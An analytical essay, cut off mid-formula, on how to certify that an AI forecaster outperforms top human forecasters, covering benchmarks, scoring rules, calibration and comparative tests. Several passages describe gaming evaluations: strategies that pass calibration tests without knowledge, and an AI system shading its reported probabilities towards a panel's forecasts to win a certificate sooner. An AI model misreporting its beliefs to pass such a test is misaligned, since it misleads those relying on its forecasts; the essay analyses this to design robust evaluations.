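# Verifying that a forecaster exceeds the best humans when outcomes resolve slowly

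## What is being certified, and why human judges cannot check it

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to events that no formula predicts well, such as an election, a ceasefire or the release of a prisoner. Since 2011 researchers have run large tournaments in which people forecast hundreds of events and the organisers score them afterwards. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, present these contests as a fair way to find out which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate, and on which topics. AI systems now compete too, and the best are about as accurate as top human forecasters on events a few months away. Nobody has comparable evidence for events years or decades away, because a tournament can only score forecasts whose outcomes are known. Anyone who wants to certify that an AI system out-predicts the best people on such distant events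 must therefore state the claim exactly, test as much of it as time allows, and find a substitute for testing the rest.

### A forecast for 2040

Some Silicon Valley philanthropists recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander described asking an AI forecaster how likely it was that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system, built by the start-up FutureSearch, took five minutes, cited 212 sources and returned 7%. A rival system from the start-up Preseen returned 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) said 5 to 10%.

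Suppose instead that a panel of top forecasters had forecast 25%. A foundation that must decide this year whether to fund the project would have two forecasts, one more than three times the other, and would not learn the outcome for fourteen years.

In this field, a *question* is a statement about the world with written rules for when and how somebody will judge whether it is true or false, or what value it takes. *Resolution* is that judgment, made once the outcome is known, and the *horizon* is the time between a forecast and the resolution. One tournament asked whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. Its questions typically resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, so the sponsor could check the forecasts.

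The question about colds is harder to resolve. The human forecaster gave a range because the wording was ambiguous, and FutureSearch raised a worse problem in its answer. The United States doesn't routinely track colds across the population, and behaviour during the pandemic distorts the baseline for 2020 to 2026, so colds might halve without anyone being able to show it. A 7% chance that colds halve is a different forecast from a 7% chance that someone can show they halved, so some of the gap between 7% and 25% could be a disagreement about the rules for resolving the question.

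The outcome in 2040 would not settle much on its own either. If colds have not halved by then, both forecasters leaned the right way. If they have, the 7% forecast could still have been sound, because events given a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen even when the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right. Judging a forecaster therefore requires many questions, and the result depends a good deal on which questions are used and who the forecaster is compared with.

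### Who the best humans are

Superforecasters are the usual stand-in for the best human forecasters. They come from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university groups that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded between 2011 and 2015 to compete at forecasting geopolitical events. The project won every year. Superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in each tournament year, and the project put them in elite teams together (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* calls them in effect the benchmark for human performance.

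The 2% threshold is an arbitrary cut-off. *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* quotes an older remark of Alexander's that two percent of forecasters were bound to be in the top two percent, and that he saw no evidence of a natural gap between them and everyone else. But luck alone does not explain their scores. Lucky forecasters should fall back towards the average in the following season, and according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the superforecasters did not do so in either of two consecutive years. However, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* finds that only about 70% kept their status from one year to the next.

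Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a group it calls Pro Forecasters, who also have a claim to be the best human forecasters. Warren Hatch, writing for Good Judgment, the company that carries on the Good Judgment Project's work, objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that these Pros are not Superforecasters. He says superforecasting is a team process, and candidates need at least 100 questions on the company's platform to be considered. Metaculus replied that every Pro has at least 176 resolved questions and the median Pro over 900, and that by its own estimate all of them have ranked in the top 0.1% of the site. Both sides are describing how they select people, and beating one group does not automatically count as beating the other.

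Which humans forecast best may also depend on the subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2021 to 2023 experiment on forecasting AI benchmarks, in which a panel of superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins and the Metaculus crowd did much better. On a broader set of 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall.

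Then there is the difference between a person and a panel. The panel's 25% is a *combined forecast*, usually the mean or median of what several people said. Combining helps because individual errors partly cancel. If each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors correlate at ρ, the mean of n forecasts has error variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If ten people's errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the error of their average has variance 0.37σ². Averaging removes nearly two-thirds of the variance without improving anyone's judgment, but the errors they share remain. Mellers and colleagues report that in the tournament data, the advantage of averaging over a typical individual came almost entirely from removing noise.

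*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* shows how widely the scores of possible human benchmarks can differ. It uses the Brier score, which measures squared error, so lower is better. Over 54 questions, the average participant scored 0.466, no better than chance. The plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, and only six individuals beat it. Three of those six also beat an average of the most recent forecasts, which scored 0.276. Nobody beat the optimised combination, which scored 0.245. The maker of an AI system that scored 0.30 on those questions could truthfully advertise that it beat the average participant and the plain average of forecasts, even though it lost to at least three participants and to the crowd forecast a careful organiser would use.

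The best individual is the most awkward of these opponents because they are identified only after the results are in. In a large field someone will have been lucky, and a system can score worse than that person without being the weaker forecaster. If the certifier names the champion in advance, the test is fairer and also easier to pass.

Among elite forecasters, the gap between an individual and a panel may be smaller. AI Impacts notes that individual superforecasters did almost as well as the Good Judgment Project's combined forecast. How the panel works also matters, since forecasters whom the project randomly assigned to interacting teams were more accurate than those working alone in all four years. The foundation is choosing between a panel and a piece of software, so the panel's median is the relevant benchmark. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large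 language models predict the future* objected that it is unfair to compare a single AI's forecast with the median of a crowd, and perhaps it is if the aim is to compare minds.

### The five parts of a claim

To be checkable, a claim that a forecaster is "better than the best humans" must specify five things that the phrase leaves open: the version of the forecaster, the *human benchmark* (the particular person, team or combined forecast it must beat), the population of questions, the horizon and the margin. The July 2026 announcement in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* is a good example because the Forecasting Research Institute, which published it and runs the ForecastBench leaderboard, was fairly open about most of them.

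| Part | What the certifier must fix | The July 2026 claim, for the top system |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster version | Model, tools, instructions, and how many runs or models it combines | Cassi AI's pipeline, which searches for context and combines several models |
| Human benchmark | Who, working how, combined how, and when | Median of superforecasters, last consulted in 2024 |
| Population of questions | The source and the rule of selection | Questions from prediction platforms, plus questions generated from data series |
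| Horizon | Shortest and longest wait for resolution | Short: a system can join the main leaderboard 50 days after submission |
| Margin | How much better, and how surely | None: "statistically indistinguishable" |

A forecasting system can change while keeping its brand name, so a certificate for one version is at best suggestive about the next. Cassi, for example, had refined its system since January. Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate that the software around a model, which guides its research and combines its answers, is worth nine months of progress in the model itself.

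Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized both the human benchmark and the questions. It objected that the 2024 forecasts came from individuals who worked largely alone and did little updating, which is not how superforecasters normally work. It also objected that some questions from prediction platforms, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be settled by anybody with a sports database, and that few decision-makers would bring them to a forecaster. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer. Its objections are still relevant because, if correct, they would narrow the claim, though they would not refute it.

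It is easy to overlook the horizon at which forecasters were tested, because only short contests have finished. The Hindustan Times notes that the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest between people and AI systems, has a four-month horizon and so does not test the ability to forecast over years, which many institutions need. *Compromising improves forecasting* retells the story of Croesus of Lydia, who sent envoys to seven oracles to ask what he would be doing 100 days after they left. Delphi correctly answered that he was making a lamb-and-tortoise stew, and he declared it the most accurate oracle. His test had the same limitation as the Metaculus Cup, since it used a 100-day horizon, and it consisted of only one question.

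Parity means that the test showed neither side to be better. It does not prove that they are equal, and it is no evidence of superiority.

A complete claim for the foundation might be that the July 2026 version of FutureSearch's system has an average Brier score at least 0.01 lower than the median of a named team of twelve superforecasters. The claim would cover questions about public-health programmes in rich countries, at horizons of ten to fifteen years. Each part is clear enough to test, and the first result would arrive in 2036.

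### Why reading the forecasts does not settle it

The obvious way round the wait is to ask some well-informed people to read both forecasts and say which is better. Suppose that these judges, having thought about colds for themselves, believe the chance is q. They consider a forecast of p, and they mean to score it by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if colds halve and 0 if they don't. The error they expect is

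q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when p equals q. So if the judges believe the chance is 25%, they will expect the AI's 7% to score worse than their own forecast by 0.18², or about 0.032. If the true chance is 7%, their own forecast is worse by the same amount. The judges cannot tell from the two numbers which of these situations they are in.

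A forecaster can only be better than its judges by disagreeing with them in the right places, and each disagreement looks like an error to the judges, even if they aren't stubborn. They can recognise a forecaster who is worse than they are or who agrees with them, but not one who is better. A system trained on their marks would mostly learn to reproduce their opinions.

Some evidence supports judging forecasters by agreement. Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which the people whose forecasts were closest to the group's combined forecast were among the most accurate. Agreement can therefore help identify good members of a crowd, but it cannot identify a forecaster that is better than the crowd, because that forecaster loses marks for the disagreements that make it better.

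A more serious reply is that judges also read the reasons for a forecast, and a good argument might move them from 25% towards 7%. This works if persuasive reasons tend to come with accurate forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. In the last season of the IARPA tournament, forecasters rated the usefulness of other people's written rationales on a five-point scale, without seeing the probabilities attached. The raters had already forecast the same questions, and their scale followed a checklist of sound forecasting practice, so they were about as well prepared as judges get. Across 5,190 rationales, the average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. It correlated at 0.62 with the length of the rationale (the square root of its word count), though length had essentially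 no relation to accuracy. The raters also did not agree much with each other.

Chance in the outcomes puts a low ceiling on correlations like the 0.07. The best alternative tested, a score that a language model derived from dozens of reasoning patterns, reached only 0.23 on the same rationales. In a second dataset, where people rated how helpful a rationale was, the ratings did better, at 0.19. When averaged over ten or more rationales per forecaster, ratings correlated with that person's accuracy at 0.40 and 0.33 in the two datasets. Judges can therefore detect some differences in accuracy, but mostly they detect bad forecasting. Within the top third of rationales by rating, a higher rating went with no detectable gain in accuracy, and a claim to beat the best humans has to be decided at the top. These rationales were also written by people, who need more effort to write longer ones. A language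 model can easily produce a long, orderly and well-sourced case for either 7% or 25%.

Using AI judges instead does not obviously help. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on answers with and without explanations. A plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by about 13 percentage points on average, and an explanation written to persuade lowered it no more than a plain one. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. The researchers could tell when a judge was misled because the questions had known answers, but a forecast for 2040 can't yet be checked that way.

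Alexander asked the two AI forecasters for the probability of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement had recently been putting a lot of money and energy into. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems probably aren't good at this kind of question, and admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people's failure to trust them. He may well be right, given how badly superforecasters have done on AI progress, but he could have dismissed excellent forecasts for the same reason.

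The strongest predictor of accuracy that Karvetski and colleagues found was a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season (0.70). A judge can check a track record without being wiser than the forecaster, but only on questions that have resolved.

### Soon, late and never

Some questions resolve within weeks or months, such as whether Brent crude will top $140 a barrel before May of a given year, an example from Metaculus' *FAQ*. A certifier can run the actual contest on such questions, and people and AI systems already have track records on them.

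Other questions, like the one about colds, resolve too late for the decision that depends on them. The evidence is then indirect: how accuracy changes as horizons lengthen, tests on past events whose outcomes the forecaster is not supposed to know, and early proxies for the outcome. There is very little direct evidence, and Astral Codex Ten points to a single study of 25-year forecasts, all made by humans.

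Some questions never resolve, because they ask how outcomes under a policy would differ from outcomes without it, or because they depend on a condition that is never met. For these questions, a certifier can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with one another and consider how much weight to give the forecaster's record on other questions.

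## Choosing a score, and why calibration alone proves little

A track record on resolved questions lists the probabilities a forecaster stated and what happened. The certifier needs a formula that turns these into one score. Forecasters usually know the formula, and under some formulas they score better by stating a probability they don't believe.

### Proper scoring rules

Absolute error, the obvious score, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. It is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Saying 100% instead lowers the expected error to 0.30. A forecaster trying to minimize absolute error would therefore round every forecast to 0% or 100%, and the certifier would learn only which side of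 50% the forecaster was on.

A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is strictly proper. For a forecast p and an outcome x it is

(p − x)²,

averaged over all the questions. The algebra that made human judges useless for a forecast about 2040 also proves that honesty is optimal here. A forecaster who believes the chance is q and reports p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest at exactly p = q.

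With the judges, q was only their opinion. When forecasts are scored against real outcomes, q is the true chance, and the forecaster further from it has the larger expected penalty. If the true chance is 0.7, a report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21. A report of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the squared distance between the report and the true chance, 0.2². Nobody observes the true chance, but over enough questions the difference shows up in the forecasters' average scores.

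Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on such questions, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were. This problem can be addressed by having both forecasters answer the same questions and taking the *paired score difference*, which is one forecaster's score minus the other's on each question. Honest reporting is still optimal because a forecaster's answers can't change the rival's score.

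Dividing by the human panel's score can reward a system for misreporting its beliefs. Developers often advertise percentage improvements over a benchmark, which statisticians call skill scores. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) warns that these are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the panel says 10%, the AI system believes 30%, and the certifier divides the system's Brier score by the panel's. The divisor is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the same error counts 81 times as much when the event doesn't happen. The system then gets its best expected score on that question by reporting about 0.5% instead of the 30% it believes. Averaging over many questions before dividing shrinks the distortion, because no single outcome then moves the divisor much. Subtracting the panel's score rather than dividing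 by it avoids the distortion altogether.

### Rare events and confident mistakes

The main rival to the Brier score is the *logarithmic score*, which I. J. Good introduced in 1952. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

−ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

It is also strictly proper. A forecaster who reports p when the chance is q loses, on average,

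q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. With a true chance of 0.7, the honest report has an expected score of 0.61 and a report of 0.9 has 0.76. So far the two rules agree.

The Brier and log scores diverge near 0% and 100%. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and a forecaster puts it at one in ten thousand. Under the Brier score, this error adds about 0.0001 to the expected loss, the same as saying 51% when the truth is 50%. Under the log score, the first error adds 0.036 and the second 0.0002, a ratio of about 180. An insurer of rare disasters would prefer the log score here, because underestimating the odds a hundredfold would make the premium a hundred times too low.

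The log score's drawback is that it penalizes confident mistakes harshly. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 1%, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log score is 4.6. If the forecaster gave it 0%, the Brier score rises only to 1, but the log score is infinite. One such forecast makes the forecaster's average log score infinite, however good the other thousand forecasts were. In practice, a certifier who uses the log score has to cap forecasts beforehand, perhaps at 0.1% and 99.9%, and the choice of cap can determine who wins.

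The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the true chance is 5%, one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 12%. Measured as the excess over the expected loss of a 5% forecast, the Brier losses are 0.0024 for the first forecaster and 0.0049 for the second, so the first wins. The log losses, measured the same way, are 0.148 and 0.029, so the second wins. Each forecaster could pick a respectable score afterwards and claim to be better, which is a good reason to write the score into the claim before anybody forecasts.

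The disagreement can be traced to the decisions people make with forecasts. Say a foundation funds a project whenever its chance of success is above a threshold c, because the project costs c for every 1 it would return. If the foundation funds a failure, it wastes c. If it turns down a success, it forgoes 1 − c. These losses are a proper score for the forecaster, but not a strictly proper one, because with a threshold of 15%, forecasts of 7% and 10% lead to the same decision and the same loss. Foster and Hart (2026) note in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision under uncertainty generates a proper score in this way.

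Averaging the foundation's losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1, equally weighted, gives half the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by 1/[c(1 − c)], which is very large near 0 and 1, gives the log score. The Brier score therefore suits clients whose thresholds could lie anywhere, and the log score suits clients who act on very small or very large probabilities. I expect most thresholds for projects like the one on colds to lie well away from 0 and 1, but a certifier of forecasts about pandemics or nuclear war could reasonably decide otherwise.

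Some questions ask for a number, such as the rate of colds in 2040, and the forecaster answers with a whole probability distribution. The usual score is then the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. To compute it, turn the question into a series of yes-or-no questions ("will the number be at most z?"), take the Brier score of each, and add them up over all values of z:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz,

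where F(z) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a number no greater than z, y is the actual number, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise.

The log score also works for distributions, but it depends only on the probability density at the number that came up. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) contrasts this with the CRPS, which gives some credit for probability placed near the right answer. Suppose a forecaster spreads its probability evenly from 10 to 20. Its log score is the same whether the outcome is 15 or 20, but infinitely bad if the outcome is 20.1. Its CRPS is 0.83 for an outcome of 15, 3.3 for 20 and 3.4 for 20.1.

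The CRPS is measured in the units of the question, so a question about millions of patients will outweigh one about percentage points if the certifier averages their scores. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* shows that average CRPS can produce unintuitive rankings for similar reasons, and proposes a way to standardise scores while keeping them proper.

### Calibration and discrimination

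Many advertisements for forecasters show only a calibration chart. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. It is easy to understand and can be measured without comparing the forecaster to another one, but it is only one part of the Brier score.

Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let group k contain n<sub>k</sub> of the N questions, let f<sub>k</sub> be the probability stated for them, and let o<sub>k</sub> be the fraction of them that happened. Let o be the fraction that happened over all N questions, also known as the base rate. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that

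Brier score = (1/N) Σ n<sub>k</sub>(f<sub>k</sub> − o<sub>k</sub>)² − (1/N) Σ n<sub>k</sub>(o<sub>k</sub> − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term is the calibration error. The second measures *discrimination*, the degree to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. It is subtracted because more discrimination lowers the score. The last term depends only on the questions.

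The first step of the proof is that the average of (f<sub>k</sub> − x)² within a group is (f<sub>k</sub> − o<sub>k</sub>)² + o<sub>k</sub>(1 − o<sub>k</sub>), by the same algebra as before with a frequency in place of a chance. The second is that the average of o<sub>k</sub>(1 − o<sub>k</sub>) over the groups equals o(1 − o) minus the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate.

Consider three forecasters who answer the same 100 questions, of which 30 resolve as true.

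| Forecaster | Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 30% on all 100 | 30 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Careful | 10% on 50, 50% on 50 | 5 of 50, 25 of 50 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Overconfident | 0% on 50, 60% on 50 | 5 of 50, 25 of 50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any of the questions apart. The overconfident forecaster is less well calibrated but much more useful, at least under the Brier score, so ranking the two by calibration alone would put them in the wrong order. Under the log score, the overconfident forecaster would lose, because five of the events it called impossible happened.

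Calibration errors are also easy to repair. The certifier or the developer can record how often events happened after each stated probability and substitute that frequency in later forecasts. The overconfident forecaster's 0% becomes 10%, its 60% becomes 50%, and its score approaches 0.17. Foster and Hart (2023) call this "calibeating" and prove that a simple procedure of this sort achieves it whatever the outcomes are. No such procedure can add discrimination that the forecasts lack. If a forecaster says 30% about everything, recalibrating its forecasts can't separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

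The 2026 paper extends Murphy's split to every proper score. It shows that a forecaster whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score is also calibrated under every other bounded proper score (one that cannot become infinite, which excludes the log score). Comparisons of discrimination are less robust, so a claim to be better than another forecaster depends more on the choice of score. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under another bounded proper score.

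The last term, o(1 − o), is easy to forget, but it is small when events are rare, which lowers the Brier score. On a set of questions where only 5% of events happen, someone who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks much better than the 0.17 in the table. Many questions about dramatic change have similarly low base rates. When forecasters use fine-grained probabilities, few forecasts repeat, so the certifier has to group nearby ones, and the measured calibration error depends partly on the grouping.

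### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows nothing can pass a calibration test, even one that covers a long sequence of varied questions. The statistician Philip Dawid formalized such a test in 1982. The tester collects all the occasions on which the forecast was close to a given value, and checks that the event happened about that often. Dawid proved that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass.

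*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example in which the tester checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of events. The forecaster says 50% on the first question and then keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes. Whenever the total is below zero, the forecaster says 100%, and whenever it is above zero, 0%. This keeps the total within 0.5 of zero, whatever the outcomes. After 100 questions, the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency, even if the forecaster has not read any of the questions.

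The full calibration test is harder to game because it checks each stated probability separately. If the forecaster doesn't randomise, an imaginary opponent who knows the forecasting method can always make the forecaster fail, by making the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and preventing it otherwise. Events given a 30% chance would then happen every time. But Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a forecaster who randomises can pass on every possible sequence of outcomes.

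Foster and Vohra's later survey, *Calibration* (2011), gives a short proof that a forecaster can be nearly calibrated without knowing anything about the events. It treats the test as a game between the forecaster, who wants a low calibration error, and an opponent called Nature, who picks the outcomes and wants a high one. If Nature has to announce its strategy in advance, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster can work out the chance of the next event, round it to, say, the nearest percentage point, and state that. Over a long sequence, these forecasts will be nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise. Since the forecaster can do well against any strategy announced in advance, there must be a single randomised strategy that does well, on average, against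 all of them without any announcement. This strategy uses only the record so far and random numbers.

The argument also applies to tests other than calibration. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that if a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of questions, and passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with a probability of at least 95%, then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with a probability of at least 95%, however the questions resolve. The same is true for other percentages.

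Adding more checks doesn't help. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass even if the tester also checks calibration on even-numbered days, on days after rain, and on every other subset of days that a computer program could pick out. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much either, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known tests. Olszewski and Sandroni proved a similar result for testers with unlimited data, as long as the tester uses only the forecasts actually made.

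Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes one exception, a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. The forecaster has to hand over a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every way events might unfold, which people can't do. A tester could in principle ask a frozen copy of an AI system for forecasts under any number of imagined histories, but Foster and Vohra point out that one test of this type may take an extremely large number of periods to fail an ignorant forecaster. Stewart describes another exception, in which the tester starts with prior beliefs about how the world works and accepts a small chance, by those beliefs, of failing a true expert.

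The theorems assume that the forecaster knows the test, that the tester assumes nothing about the events, and that each outcome becomes known before the next forecast. The ignorant strategies depend on the third assumption because they correct themselves as results come in. A contest on slow questions is automatically protected against them when everyone must submit all forecasts before the first question resolves. All the events might happen or none might, and no fixed list of forecasts is calibrated in both cases.

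But a forecaster can look well calibrated without these techniques, just by knowing the base rate. If about 30% of a platform's questions usually resolve as true, forecasting 30% for every question will produce a good calibration chart, even if every forecast is locked in beforehand. I think this is the more realistic worry, at least for systems whose developers aren't trying to cheat. A system trained to be calibrated may learn how often things happen in general without learning much about which things will happen.

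Foster and Vohra's survey also describes a quick test, devised by Fortnow and Vohra, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Cheating on some simple tests therefore requires far more computation than running them. Foster and Vohra conclude that one should be sceptical when a vastly more complicated forecaster passes a simple test. Their warning applies to a large language model that does well on a calibration chart, which is a very simple test.

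Using a proper score for a single forecaster doesn't avoid the problem. A Brier score of 0.21 is as good as possible if every event had a true chance of 70%, but poor if the events were predictable. The certifier doesn't know which is the case. As Foster and Vohra put it, proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate a single forecaster against an unknown truth.

### What changes when there is a rival

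*On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) observes that any test of a single expert can compare two if the tester runs it on both and ranks them when one passes and the other fails. But two competent forecasters will usually both pass, which leaves the comparison inconclusive. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) proposed a better method called cross-calibration. The tester looks at the occasions when a particular *pair* of forecasts occurred. Suppose that on 200 questions the AI system said 7% and the human panel said 25%. Both may be well calibrated over all their forecasts, but they can't both be on these 200 questions, because 7% implies about 14 events and 25% implies about 50.

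Feinberg and Stewart prove two results about this test, assuming that forecasters announce their forecasts simultaneously and see each outcome before the next round. A true expert passes with probability one, whatever the rivals do. If a true expert is taking part, an ignorant rival fails with probability one, except when the truth belongs to a set of possibilities that is "small" in a technical, topological sense. A set that is small in this sense can still be probable, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. To pass alongside the expert, a rival must eventually agree with the expert nearly all the time, and no strategy chosen in ignorance does that for most of the ways the world could be.

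Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, reached a similar conclusion with a test that identifies the informed one of two experts within a fixed, finite time. It amounts to a likelihood ratio: for each question, divide the probability that forecaster B gave to the actual outcome by the probability that forecaster A gave to it, and multiply the ratios together. If A knows the true chance q and B says p, the expected ratio on one question is

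q × (p/q) + (1 − q) × (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 1.

So on average B cannot gain on A, whatever B has learned from earlier outcomes. The chance that B ever leads by a factor of 20 is therefore at most one in 20. A's lead tends to grow as long as the two keep disagreeing. The logarithm of the accumulated ratio is the difference between the two total log scores, so anyone who compares forecasters by log score on the same questions is already running this kind of test.

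Comparison with a rival can expose ignorance that a test of one forecaster would miss. Suppose that each day somebody secretly flips a coin to decide whether the chance of rain is 90% or 10%. Anyone who can't see the coin faces a 50% chance of rain every day. A forecaster who always says 50% is therefore correct given what an outsider can know, and any test that never fails a correct forecaster has to pass them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein trace the impossibility theorems to the fact that a random choice among possible true probabilities is equivalent to another possible true probability. A rival who sees the coin will say 90% or 10% and get an expected Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the forecaster who always says 50%.

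All this assumes that one of the contestants knows the true probabilities, and nobody thinks superforecasters do. Foster and Vohra report a further theorem by Olszewski and Sandroni (2009): if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can all independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. That looks fatal for contests between people and machines. It concerns tests that try to establish whether a forecaster *knows the truth*, however, and the foundation is asking for less. It wants to know whether the system is closer to the truth than the panel is. On any question with true chance q, where the system says p and the panel says r, the expected difference in their Brier scores is

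(p − q)² − (r − q)²,

which is negative exactly when the system is closer. Neither of them has to be right.

The 200 disputed questions show how the two ideas differ. The system wins on Brier score if fewer than 16% of the events happen, since 16% is the midpoint between its 7% forecast and the panel's 25%. If 30 of the 200 happen, or 15%, the system narrowly beats the panel, and both fail cross-calibration badly. A certifier could truthfully call the system better than the best humans on these questions, but a client who took its 7% at face value would underestimate the chances by about half. It seems sensible to publish both the Brier comparison and the cross-calibration result.

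Only questions on which the two forecasters disagree help show which is better, so the sample must include enough such questions. The forecasters must also submit their forecasts without seeing each other's, since otherwise the weaker one can copy the stronger.

A more recent approach replaces tests with a contract whose payoff depends on the outcomes. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) shows that when a real expert can acquire information after signing, under some conditions the expert accepts the contract and a charlatan refuses it. Such contracts make forecasters care about their payoff, whereas most real contests make them care about coming first.

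### Prizes for coming first

A proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal for a forecaster who wants a good expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) is about forecasters who instead want the single prize that goes to the best score. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. This worsens her expected Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225, but quadruples her chance of the prize.

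Lichtendahl and Winkler had studied this game in 2007 and found that people who care about rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Contestants do aim for rank in practice. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, runs an annual contest on the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

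The Good Judgment Project also rewarded rank, since it gave superforecaster status to the top 2% by Brier score. Some superforecasters, the usual human benchmark, may therefore have gained that status partly by gambling. The effect can't be very large, given that about 70% of them kept their status the following year. Gambling may even make a crowd's combined forecast more accurate. Lichtendahl and colleagues found in 2013 that, under certain assumptions about what forecasters know, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts beat the simple average anyway, and that those methods can use honest reports.

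For an AI developer, the top of a public leaderboard is a prize of this kind. A certificate is too, but it can distort forecasts in the opposite direction. Suppose the certificate goes to any system whose advantage over the panel is statistically significant, meaning large compared with its random variation. Let the true chance be 7% on each of many independent questions, and let the panel forecast 25%. If the system honestly reports 7%, its expected advantage per question is 0.0324 and the standard deviation is 0.092, a ratio of 0.35. If it reports 20%, the advantage falls to 0.0155, but the standard deviation falls proportionally more, to 0.026, so the ratio rises to 0.61. A system with access to the panel's forecasts could thus earn its certificate sooner by moving its own most of the way towards them. Requiring an advantage of at least 0.01 makes reporting 20% worse than reporting 7%,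 though 15% would still beat both. A better defence is to keep the panel's forecasts secret until the system has submitted its own.

Can one design a contest with a single winner in which honesty is always the best policy? Witkowski and colleagues prove that it's impossible if the rules determine the winner without any element of chance. There are only finitely many possible winners and infinitely many probabilities to report, so some change in a report must leave the result as it was, and honesty is then not strictly better. Their remedy is a lottery, which they call ELF. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins the prize for an event with probability

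1/n + (1/n) × [R<sub>i</sub> − average R of the others],

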